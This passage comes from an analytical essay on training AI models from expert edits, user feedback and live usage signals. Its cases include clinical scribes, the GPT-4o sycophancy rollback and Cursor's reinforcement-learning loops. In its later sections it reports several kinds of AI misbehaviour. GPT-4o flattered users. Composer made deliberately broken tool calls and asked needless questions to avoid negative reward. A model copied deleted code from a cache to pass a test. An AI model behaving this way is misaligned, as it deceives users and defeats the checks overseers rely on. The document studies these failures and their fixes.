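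Under these assumptions, imitation works best if the edited versions are close to ideal, either because users edit thoroughly or because the drafts were good. Suppose the model's drafts differ from ideal behaviour by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.75. The edited versions then differ from ideal behaviour by at most (1 − 0.75) × 0.4 = 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't remove this gap, because the model is copying imperfect answers.

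Preference learning can use half-finished edits because the edited answer only has to be better than the draft. However, the logged pairs of drafts and edits must cover the kinds of answer the trained model might later give. Learning from the size of each edit is the most efficient method when the edits stop well short of ideal and the pairs cover too little. It still requires that the original model sometimes produce near-ideal answers and that the size of an edit be easy to predict from the draft.

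A developer will rarely know which of these conditions holds, so Misra and colleagues propose two combinations. Early ensembling multiplies the imitation loss by a chosen weight, adds it to the preference loss, and trains one model on the sum. Late ensembling trains several models separately and chooses among them during use. It favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, with a bonus for models it has seldom tried.

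In their experiments, a language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the users by editing a smaller model's summaries and emails to satisfy a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A thorough editor applied the whole list, and a partial editor applied a random part of it. The logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails for each editor. The test used 200 new drafts, all edited by the thorough editor. The table shows the average size of an edit relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

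| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did much better on summaries when the training edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. The results for preference learning fit the theory less well. Preference learning beat imitation on emails whichever editor supplied the log, but after training on thorough edits to summaries, it left the user more work than no training did. After training on partial edits to summaries, it beat imitation, but the order reversed (0.78 to 0.77) when a different model played the user in the test. The DPO models also tended to repeat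 themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions.

The two combinations are the safer choice. Averaged over three runs, each fell short of the best method by at most 0.16 in any setting, while imitation fell short by up to 0.58 and preference learning by up to 0.87. Neither combination is clearly better than the other.

Misra and colleagues never trained a model on edit cost, because the method was hard to implement. In their experiments, they used edit cost only to choose among finished models. Their simulated users also edited for style and format, so the results don't measure how well any of the methods handles errors such as a wrong drug. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) used people's edits to clinical notes. Its method aligns the draft with the edited version and makes the rejected wording less probable, and it did better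 than DPO. Jeong and colleagues object that this approach treats every clinician's edit as a correct target.

### One correction, three lessons

Suppose the blood thinner in the doctor's discharge summary is apixaban, and the record x mentions both that it was stopped and the blood test. The model writes y: "Pneumonia treated. Continue apixaban. See family doctor in one week." The doctor signs y′: "Pneumonia treated. Stop apixaban. See family doctor in one week for blood test."

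Training the model to imitate the signed version makes all 13 of its words more probable, including the nine the model wrote itself. The model learns to write "Stop" here, and "Continue" becomes less likely only because "Stop" takes some of its probability. The model also becomes more likely to write "Pneumonia treated", which the doctor may not have bothered to improve.

DPO concentrates on where the two versions differ. Both begin with the same two words after the same record, so those words cancel out. At the third word, training pushes the probability of "Stop" up and that of "Continue" down, as the doctor would want. Training also favours the longer version. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI-written notes and deleted 2,274. A model trained on many such pairs may learn that longer notes are better.

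The cost method counts one replaced word and three added ones, so c = 4, or 0.4 of the draft's ten words. The model receives only that number, and the number from a single edit doesn't show which words were wrong. The blood test also counts three times as much as the drug because it took three words instead of one. If the doctor had missed the drug and added only the blood test, the cost would have been 3, so training on cost alone rewards a model for errors that doctors don't notice.

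The size of an edit is a poor measure of harm in real notes too. The California physicians gave the top severity rating, 5, to a draft that wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, an error that an editor could fix in a few words. The trial's ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, yet gave full marks for safety to all 26 drafts they rated. They seem to have rewritten a great deal that they didn't consider dangerous, though there were only three of them and the ratings and word counts may come from different notes.

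### Edits compared with rubrics

The doctor's paid rubric includes a rule against listing stopped drugs. The rule covers every patient and every drug, and its weight shows how much the mistake matters. Her edit corrects only one line in one patient's summary. A model could learn from it that a summary should follow the latest entry in the record, that doctors usually stop apixaban after pneumonia, or that doctors like short commands. Only further edits can show which lesson is right, and some of the wrong ones will fit many patients.

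Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest how much the missing reason matters. Their method, CIPHER, has a language model write down a guess at the preference behind each edit, then adds the guesses from similar cases to the instructions for the next draft, without retraining the model. Over 200 rounds with a simulated user, this cut total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. When the model received the true preferences instead, editing fell by 86% and 94%. For emails, showing the model past edits without explanation hardly helped. The comparison favors written reasons, because the simulated user followed a written list exactly, whereas a doctor may not be able to put all her reasons into words. The only check with human editors involved three people, and the researchers had told them which preference to apply.

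An edit captures more than a rubric when the right answer depends on details that the rubric's author wouldn't think of. A neurosurgeon told Guo and colleagues that insurers approve some operations only if the note records a certain number of weeks of physiotherapy. Rheumatologists found that notes lacked a grading of disease activity as low, moderate or high. Another clinician asks patients about "black stool" but wants the note to read "patient denies melena". A general rubric for clinical notes might omit all of these points, while an edit supplies the exact wording where it belongs.

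Developers can try to get both by turning edits into written reasons. Jeong and colleagues had a language model describe the intention behind each atomic edit, and they found it easier to isolate the real change from these descriptions than from the notes. But the descriptions are still guesses. A model would probably infer that the clinician who wrote "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection did so because the evidence was weak, and a rubric built on that guess would reward doubt the clinician may not have felt.

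## When a correction teaches the model the right lesson

An edit can be right for the patient and still be a bad training example. A correction is usable if the model's input contained enough information to produce the corrected answer and other experts would want the same change.

### Two tests and four corrections

Suppose the laboratory calls while the doctor is reading a draft discharge summary and reports that the patient's potassium is 5.9, which is too high. The doctor adds the number. Any colleague would want it there, so the edit passes the second test. It fails the first because the model never received the result. Training on the signed version makes the model more likely to write "potassium 5.9" when the record contains no such value. This edit can't teach the model to predict future laboratory results. After enough similar edits, the model may learn that summaries usually contain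 a potassium value and start inventing plausible ones.

This is an ungrounded edit, meaning that it relies on information the model did not have access to. It can still show the developer that the tool needs a connection to the laboratory's system, but it doesn't belong among the training examples.

The doctor also turns a paragraph into bullet points without changing the medical content. Another doctor might turn them back into a paragraph, so this edit is personal and fails the second test. If one editor supplies much of the log, a model trained on it will write to her taste for everyone else. The developer can still improve her own drafts by storing the preference and adding it to the model's instructions only for her, much as Gao and colleagues did with CIPHER.

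Then she notices that the draft leaves out an antibiotic the patient has to take for five more days, and adds it. The prescription is in the notes the model received, and every doctor would want it in the summary. This edit passes both tests, and training on it can teach the model to read the prescriptions more carefully.

At the end of a night shift, a clinician reads a draft that correctly tells a patient to stop apixaban. She sees the drug on the admission list and changes "stop" to "continue". The draft was right, so the model has nothing to learn from her correction. Checking the edit against the full record should expose the mistake, but a careless check may stop at the admission list and wrongly confirm the edit. A colleague would probably object, but the log rarely contains a colleague's opinion. The two tests therefore remove many bad lessons but don't prove that the expert was right.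 Paid experts also make mistakes, but a vendor can commission a second opinion.

### How common ungrounded edits are

Jeong and colleagues studied these problems in notes from 30,000 consultations in the United States between 2023 and 2026, in which clinicians from more than 50 specialties used an AI scribe. They examined the part of each note where the clinician interprets the findings and plans the treatment. They then developed a classification with three questions, based on earlier research and a language model's descriptions of the intention behind each atomic edit.

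The first is whether the edit changes clinical content or only its presentation. Clinical edits can correct an error, add missing information, cut inessential detail, change how certain a statement sounds, or make it more specific, such as by replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin".

For clinical edits, the second question is whether the model's input supports the change. If the draft mentions a cough that appears nowhere in the notes, deleting it is a grounded edit, because missing evidence can also support a change. An ungrounded edit may still be accurate, as the potassium result was.

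The third question is whether most clinicians would make the change (a global edit) or only one person or group prefers it (a personal edit). Most personal edits concern presentation, but some are clinical, because doctors also differ in how much they hedge and how much detail they include.

Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. Their language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the authors reviewed a random 20 of those and confirmed 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With so few notes reviewed, the share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The estimate also leaves out any ungrounded edits in notes the model didn't flag, which would raise the true figure.

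The estimate is for notes with at least one ungrounded edit, so the share of edits that are ungrounded may be much lower. If one of a doctor's ten edits to a note comes from a telephone call, the whole note counts toward the estimate. A developer who discarded that note would also lose the nine good edits. The researchers therefore tried to sort the edits one by one.

### What happened when models learned from the edits

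No public collection of clinicians' edits exists, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial one from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They selected 5,821 admissions and had three small open models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) summarise each hospital stay from the earlier notes. Another model, GPT-5.5, then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written at the time, first in clinical content and then in style.

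The clinicians' summaries contained facts missing from the earlier notes, so the simulated edits added ungrounded material that real clinicians had thought worth recording. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and found all of them reasonable. About 60% of the edits to Llama's drafts were grounded, 28% were ungrounded, and the rest changed only the presentation.

The researchers then used GPT-5.5 as an edit tagger, which finds each atomic edit and answers the three questions about it. A filter reverses the unwanted edits. Suppose the doctor changes "continue apixaban" to "stop apixaban", adds the potassium result and introduces bullet points. Filtering out ungrounded edits removes only the potassium result. Filtering out personal edits as well turns the bullet points back into a paragraph, so the model trains on its own draft with just the apixaban instruction corrected.

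A mistake by the tagger can do more harm than losing one example. If it wrongly marks "stop apixaban" as unsupported by the notes, the filter restores "continue apixaban", and the model is trained to repeat its original error. When the tagger is unsure about such a correction, it would be safer to leave out the whole example, even though its other edits would be lost.

Each model learned by imitating the edited summaries. Training on all the edits made the models' new summaries more similar to the clinicians' but less faithful to the earlier notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in medical terms with the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.229 to 0.359 for Gemma, from 0.253 to 0.380 for Qwen and from 0.290 to 0.363 for Llama. All three measures of how well the notes supported the summaries fell for every model. On one of them, a five-point scale for accuracy, Gemma lost 0.18 points, Qwen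 1.45 and Llama 0.97.

For Qwen, the researchers also removed the ungrounded edits in stages to see how much each portion mattered:

| Training data | Overlap in medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits removed | 0.382 | 78.3% | 2.2 |
| 50% removed | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.4 |
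| 75% removed | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.7 |
| All ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.3 |

The ungrounded edits caused most of the loss in accuracy and contributed almost nothing to the overlap. A developer who measured only overlap would see no reason to filter them out, because the model trained on every edit scores slightly higher on that measure. The table also suggests that even an imperfect filter is useful, since the summaries became more accurate each time more of these edits were removed.

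The filtered result looks less reassuring given how much longer the summaries became. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on all edits and 220 after training without the ungrounded ones. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a summary from the filtered model contains about 2.4 times as many unsupported claims as one from the untrained model, and a summary from the model trained on all edits contains about 6.3 times as many. The longer summaries also contain many more supported facts, so they may still be an improvement, but the doctor has more to check.

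The stricter filter also removes personal edits. With it, Qwen and Llama got their best scores for how well the notes supported their summaries, but the summaries matched the clinicians' less closely than with the milder filter. Some of the edits the stricter filter discarded as personal were evidently useful.

Jeong and colleagues found the same problem when they trained the models on summaries that clinicians had written themselves. The models' summaries then had less support in the notes, on every measure and for every model. A person who writes a summary from scratch knows things that the model doesn't, just as an editor does. A developer who pays for examples can avoid this by giving the expert and the model the same file, as with the invented pupil in the task for Mercor. A company that buys old notes from a hospital doesn't have that protection, even though experts wrote the notes.

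### How far to trust the experiment

The automatic measures might have missed something a clinician would notice, so eight nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. They saw pairs in random order, each with one summary from an untrained model and one from a trained model, and judged which summary the notes supported better. Three nurse practitioners judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment and counted a three-way split as a tie.

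The model trained on all edits won two of its ten comparisons with the untrained model and lost eight. Without the ungrounded edits, the trained model won three, tied six and lost one. With the stricter filter, it won five, tied one and lost four.

These results point the same way as the automatic measures, but they cover only ten admissions. If the two models were equally good, one of them would still win by at least eight to two about 11% of the time by chance. The four losses under the stricter filter are also hard to reconcile with its good automatic scores, and the sample is too small to show which to believe.

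The simulated edits are the larger weakness. They lengthened Qwen's training drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas doctors in the emergency department study added an average of 73 words to each AI-written note. Real editors with patients waiting would probably leave more of the draft unchanged, including some of its mistakes, and the filter does not address mistakes that nobody corrected.

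The filter is also imprecise. Its tagger agreed with clinicians in 75% to 80% of cases on whether an edit was grounded, depending on which model had written the draft. It agreed with the nurse practitioners in 13 of 25 cases (52%) on whether an edit was global or personal. Guessing would have done about as well, because the tagger had labelled almost equal numbers of these edits global and personal. The three nurse practitioners who judged each edit all agreed in only 16 of the 25 cases, which suggests that the question is hard to answer from a single edit.

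A real log also lets researchers compare edits across doctors. If 40 doctors in different hospitals keep adding the date of the next blood test, the edit is clearly more than one doctor's habit. The artificial dataset doesn't allow this comparison because it contains only one clinician's summary for each stay.

GPT-5.5 both made the edits and sorted them, which may have made the sorting easier. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to tag and filter the edits instead, the share of supported claims in Qwen's summaries recovered to 83.5%, compared with 88.0% when GPT-5.5 did the filtering. The filter still helped, so the main finding doesn't depend entirely on one model. Some edits may also look ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks a note that the clinician had read.

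Five of the six authors list Abridge AI, which sells an AI scribe, as an affiliation, and the company also supports the sixth author's laboratory. They don't name the scribe that produced the 30,000 notes. A company with a large store of edits has a commercial interest in those edits being valuable, and the authors report that they are valuable after filtering. But they also report that unfiltered edits teach a model to invent facts, which is unfavorable to such a company. Independent researchers should repeat the work on real edits.

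### The dispute over objections in conversation

Experts who use a chat window may object to an answer and leave the rewriting to the model. Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is, and their evidence comes from ordinary chats with users who were not chosen for their expertise.

Liu and colleagues consider this feedback noisy, partly because it is hard to find. They labelled 108 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' messages in the later turns contained feedback. With their best instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback, so a developer who used it to collect training data would also train on ordinary conversation.

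The team then had a stronger model answer requests that had led to a complaint, once given only the request and once also given the first answer and the complaint. A reward model, a program trained to score answers, compared the two versions. The version that used the complaint won 19% of the comparisons when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint.

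That jump has two possible explanations. The user may have asked for something new, such as chart labels she had not mentioned before. In that case the first answer had no avoidable fault, the complaint resembles the laboratory's telephone call, and the feedback is a poor lesson for the model. Or the first answer did have a fault that the scorer overlooked until the user complained, which means the scorer is unreliable.

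Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue for the second. To be sure that the errors were real, they had a model plant them in good answers to 500 difficult requests, many about code or mathematics. In one example, the planted error removes the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. The model that planted each error also wrote a comment explaining how to fix it.

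A large model fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. In the tables, a small model improved from 49.2% to 80.8% with the comment, but the figures in the text are 42.7% and 77.9%. Less informative comments helped less. Comments indicating only that something was wrong raised the large model's rate by 3 percentage points and the small model's by 10. Users' comments in real conversations also helped both models.

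The LLM judge missed the small model's repairs less often than the large model's. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed a planted error, the judge chose that revision 81% of the time for the small model and 55% for the large one. For real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that models are bad at judging revisions of errors they are bad at repairing. They had the large model judge the small model's revisions of planted errors. It judged correctly 88% of the time when it could repair the error unaided and 72% of the time when it could repair the error only with a comment. The judges also tended to favour polish. Compared with revisions made without comments, those made with comments more often changed the facts or reasoning and less often improved the tone or layout.

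The results for planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. The results for real conversations are much weaker because the automatic check for a fix agreed poorly with a human annotator. The team measured agreement on 63 of the check's decisions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

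The model that checked for a fix saw the user's complaint, but the judge that compared the revisions didn't. The same difference changed the result from 19% to 48% in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so we can't tell from the real conversations alone which explanation is right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did try to remove complaints that applied only to one user, and a human annotator accepted 86% of the 165 decisions they checked. This makes their explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the other.

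Neither comparison of revised answers shows what a model would learn from training on the feedback. The comments on planted errors also had an advantage over experts' objections, because their author knew exactly what was wrong. An expert is more likely than an ordinary user to be right about her own field, but she may object because of something the model could not have seen.

When an LLM judge compared the original answers with corrupted versions that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It did much worse on long revisions that differed in many ways at once. Developers might therefore get better judgments of experts' edits by showing the judge the draft with and without one small, self-contained edit, so that a change of layout doesn't obscure a change of dose. Even then, the judge could recognise a good edit only if it had the relevant facts.

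### Approval is easier to win than a correction is to fake

A correction identifies something to change, whereas approval shows only that a user liked the result, possibly for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues found that the requests preceding praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for agreeing to an inappropriate request, and others were encouraging it to continue a harmful task. They also found that training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones could make it worse.

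The best-known failure of this kind began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

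The ratings were one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, so they probably contributed but can't be treated as the only cause.

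A useful signal, such as users' ratings, can lead training to favour flattery if it is given too much weight. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth as much as the main reward, the frank answer wins by 0.86 to 0.78. If they count for half as much as the main reward, the flattering answer wins by 1.05 to 0.95, even though users rate both answers the same as before.

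Corrections are less vulnerable to flattery because the expert has to supply the better text. A model can't obtain a correction by being agreeable, and a doctor correcting a discharge summary is unlikely to add compliments. But a log of corrections also contains approval. If the developer treats every unedited draft as a good answer, training can reward the model for writing whatever doctors sign without objection.

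Experts have some protection against this. A physician who knows the right dose won't be pleased by a wrong one, however politely the model presents it. She is less protected when the answer is uncertain. If she already suspects lupus, she may be glad to sign a draft that agrees with her and leaves out a test result that counts against lupus. The professionals in GDPval also noticed formatting and slide layout, so experts evidently respond to appearance too. OpenAI's accounts don't separate experts' ratings from those of other users, so we can't tell from them how large the difference is.

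A whole profession can also share an incentive. Most of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed said that billing, legal or evidential requirements influenced their edits. Suppose doctors routinely add details from the record that help a hospital get paid but make the summary harder for the family doctor to use. These edits pass both tests, because the notes support them and other doctors make them too, so the model learns to include billing details at the expense of the summary's usefulness to the family doctor.

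OpenAI's own experts were fairly good judges of the GPT-4o update. Before the release, experienced model designers spent time with it, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The designers knew a great deal about how the model should behave, but OpenAI had also asked them to look for faults, while the users were trying to get something done. A doctor signing summaries at the end of her shift is in the users' position, whatever her qualifications. If a developer pays her to review the same summaries a week later, she may notice faults she had approved.

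## Corrections that later events can check: software and science

A correction looks the same in a usage log whether it was right or wrong. The clinician who mistakenly changed "stop apixaban" to "continue apixaban" left what looked like an ordinary edit. But if the family doctor rings the ward the next day and the hospital sends out an amended summary, a developer who can see the amendment knows that the clinician's edit was wrong and not to train on it.

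How useful a later event is as a check depends on how often wrong corrections pass it. Suppose 80 of 100 corrections are right, and 95% of those pass. If 30% of the wrong ones also pass, the developer keeps 76 right corrections and 6 wrong ones, so 93% are right. If 80% of the wrong ones pass, the developer keeps 16 wrong ones and only 83% are right, barely more than the 80% without a check.

Software is the best field for checking experts' corrections against later events. Developers can see whether code runs and whether it stays in the project, and the tool that suggested the code can often record both.

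### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Engadget, 2026) reports that SpaceX bought the editor's maker in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November. The training results came out under the old name.

The company first trained on live behaviour with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit while they type. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

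0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The reward of zero for showing no suggestion matters because the code sometimes contains no clue to what the programmer will do next. Training on a doctor's ungrounded edit would encourage the model to guess in that situation, whereas this reward encourages it to show nothing.

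Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative to the old model, they nearly cancel. Suppose programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions. They would now see 79 and accept 38.4% of them, still about 30, and dismiss 49 instead of 70. Programmers were interrupted less often, but the figures don't show that they got more useful code.

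*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor serves the current version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. It records how they respond, collecting billions of tokens (pieces of words or code), then turns the responses into rewards and uses those to update the model's weights. If the new version shows no significant drop in performance on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, Cursor releases it and the loop starts again. Each round takes about five hours.

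The speed keeps the data fresh, so the rewards still reflect how the current model behaves. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh data gives a noisy signal and requires large batches. With older data, training would also be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

They also explain why a company that can simulate programming tasks would bother with real users. A simulated computer can closely resemble a real one, but people are much harder to simulate accurately, which is a weakness of Misra and colleagues' simulated editors.

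Cursor tested the method in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. For Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that persisted in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. The effects on edits and messages are small. If 80 of every 100 edits persisted before and the change is relative, about 82 persist now. The figures are Cursor's own, and its announcement includes no sample sizes or margins of error.

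A small improvement can still be useful if the company can repeat it several times a day, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds produced these gains or whether later rounds added as much as earlier ones.

### What it means when code stays

When code stays in a project, the programmer has had a chance to run it, build on it and discover whether it breaks anything. A signed discharge summary usually hasn't been tested this way. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a bug that appears only when thousands of customers use the program can take months to surface.

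When the loop produces a new version every five hours, a fault found after 90 days may come from a model that is 432 versions old. The developer therefore has to choose between recent evidence that an edit looked acceptable and older evidence that it worked. The developer can still train on the older repaired code, by imitation or as a preference pair, but it no longer shows what the current model gets wrong.

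GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned the model behind its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A model that offers only closing brackets would do very well on this measure but save programmers little work. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. Its newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. These are company figures too, and code that programmers keep may still be bad.

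Another Cursor tool, Bugbot, reviews pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer proposes for a shared project, and reports possible bugs. The merge, when the changes enter the project, provides a clearer later event to learn from. At that point, Cursor uses an AI model to check which of the reported bugs the programmer fixed, and calls the proportion fixed the resolution rate. This rate rose from roughly 52% to more than 70% over about 40 experiments, according to *Building a better Bugbot*.

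Those experiments changed the tool first and measured the effect afterwards. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* describes how Bugbot now also learns from individual reviews. Bugbot turns reactions and replies to its comments, along with human reviewers' own comments, into candidate rules. For example, a programmer might reply that a warning is pointless because another part of the project already prevents the error. Bugbot keeps the rules that gain further support and disables those that stop being useful. The rules become extra instructions, like the written preferences in Gao and colleagues' CIPHER, so a bad one is easy to remove.

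Bugbot does hundreds of thousands of reviews a day, according to Cursor, so later reviews can show whether other programmers agree with a rule. The artificial hospital data did not allow this comparison.

The resolution rate has its own weaknesses. A programmer may fix a harmless oddity because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a real bug to meet a deadline. The rate also depends on an AI model's judgment of whether a bug was fixed.

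A merge also doesn't always mean that a second person approved the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests written by AI agents and merged into significant projects in May and June 2026. No human other than the author had reviewed 44.3% of them. The share reviewed by another person ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, though the ranking is uncertain because there were so few pull requests for each tool. A developer who wants to count merges as expert approval should first find out who reviewed them.

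### How Composer learned to avoid bad rewards

A model can raise its reward without doing better work, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from live training in which the model exploited the way Cursor had counted missing results.

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as opening a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

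Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0, so the model has an incentive to make broken calls. Training can't directly reinforce an example that the developer has discarded, but it makes ordinary failures less probable, and some of that probability presumably shifted to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, making an honest attempt the better choice.

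In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and a question contains no edit that anyone could reject.

A model is often right to ask a question instead of making an edit. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, the model should ask when its chance of success is below 50% and edit when it is above. Cursor's actual reward differed in a way that Jackson and colleagues don't explain, so the incentive to ask never gave way to an incentive to edit. Without a fix, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring the model and adjusted the reward function until the rate of editing was stable. It hasn't published the new formula.

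Tab's reward treats silence in much the same way, and it works as intended there because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But when a programmer asks Composer to repair a program and gets an unnecessary question, a reward of zero doesn't account for the time the programmer loses.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. The two cases support this only partly. Cursor found the needless questions through its own monitoring, and users' irritation had evidently not lowered the reward enough to stop the model from asking them. Users' objections can expose a hack only if the company records them and gives them enough weight.

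Models also learn hacks when they are trained without live users. An early version of Copilot's newer model learned to write overlong suggestions padded with comments, which explain code to a human reader and do nothing when the program runs. GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. On one task, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file and passed the test without doing the exercise. Cursor used other AI agents to monitor the training and find such cases.

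### How much of the training is live

The published accounts of later models don't say what share of their training was live, but they give simulated training by far the larger role. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that first learned from a large collection of code and then practised in copies of real Cursor sessions. The model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for the open model it started from and 44.2% for Composer 1.5. These gains aren't directly comparable with those in the live A/B test, which measured something different. Cursor designed the benchmark itself, using tasks from its own engineers' work.

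Federico Cassano led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov is from Fireworks, which supplied much of the computing infrastructure. They explained the division of labour in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cassano called live training "pretty inefficient" at present, because every update needs a very large amount of data and expensive processors sit idle while it arrives.

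In a simulation, a developer can also have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user asks once and gets one answer, so the developer can't make the group comparison used in most reinforcement learning. If that answer fails, the developer can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was hard. Failures in live training also waste the user's time and lose the company goodwill, whereas failed experiments in a simulation use only computing time.

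The most basic limit is that people have to want to use the model before they can correct it. Dzhulgakov compared live training to the cherry on the cake, and Cassano said that Cursor can only use it to improve a model that is already good, not to create one from scratch.

A company without many users can't train a model this way. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Tab's training in an open code editor. The team changed the editor to report whether a programmer accepted a suggestion within ten seconds, but it had too few users and used an LLM judge to score the suggestions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, just above the 6.5 of a model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters. Since an LLM judge supplied both the training signal and the test score, the result shows that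 the software works but is weak evidence of what programmers would have accepted.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the computing budget went to extra training and reinforcement learning. That figure covers all the training Cursor did on top of the open model, so it doesn't show how much went to live feedback. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

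Training for the next model made more use of the logs. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, says the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how people and agents work on software. Unlike the five-hour loop, training on a stored session can teach a model what programmers usually do next without rewarding it for an edit that lasted. The training also included difficult constructed problems. Engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents built the practice environment. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer round of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours.

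Programmers' behaviour therefore works as training data, but Cursor uses it alongside a great deal of other training. Although Cursor has perhaps the most favourable conditions of any company for using such data, it still spends much of its effort on tasks that it makes up and can check automatically.

### Why an experiment seldom settles a scientist's correction

Suppose an AI research tool suggests to a biologist that a certain protein makes tumour cells resistant to a drug. She rejects the idea because it seems to conflict with a paper she remembers. The tool logs the rejection, and nobody does the experiment. If the idea was right, training on her rejection makes the model less likely to propose it again, and no later event will show that she was wrong.

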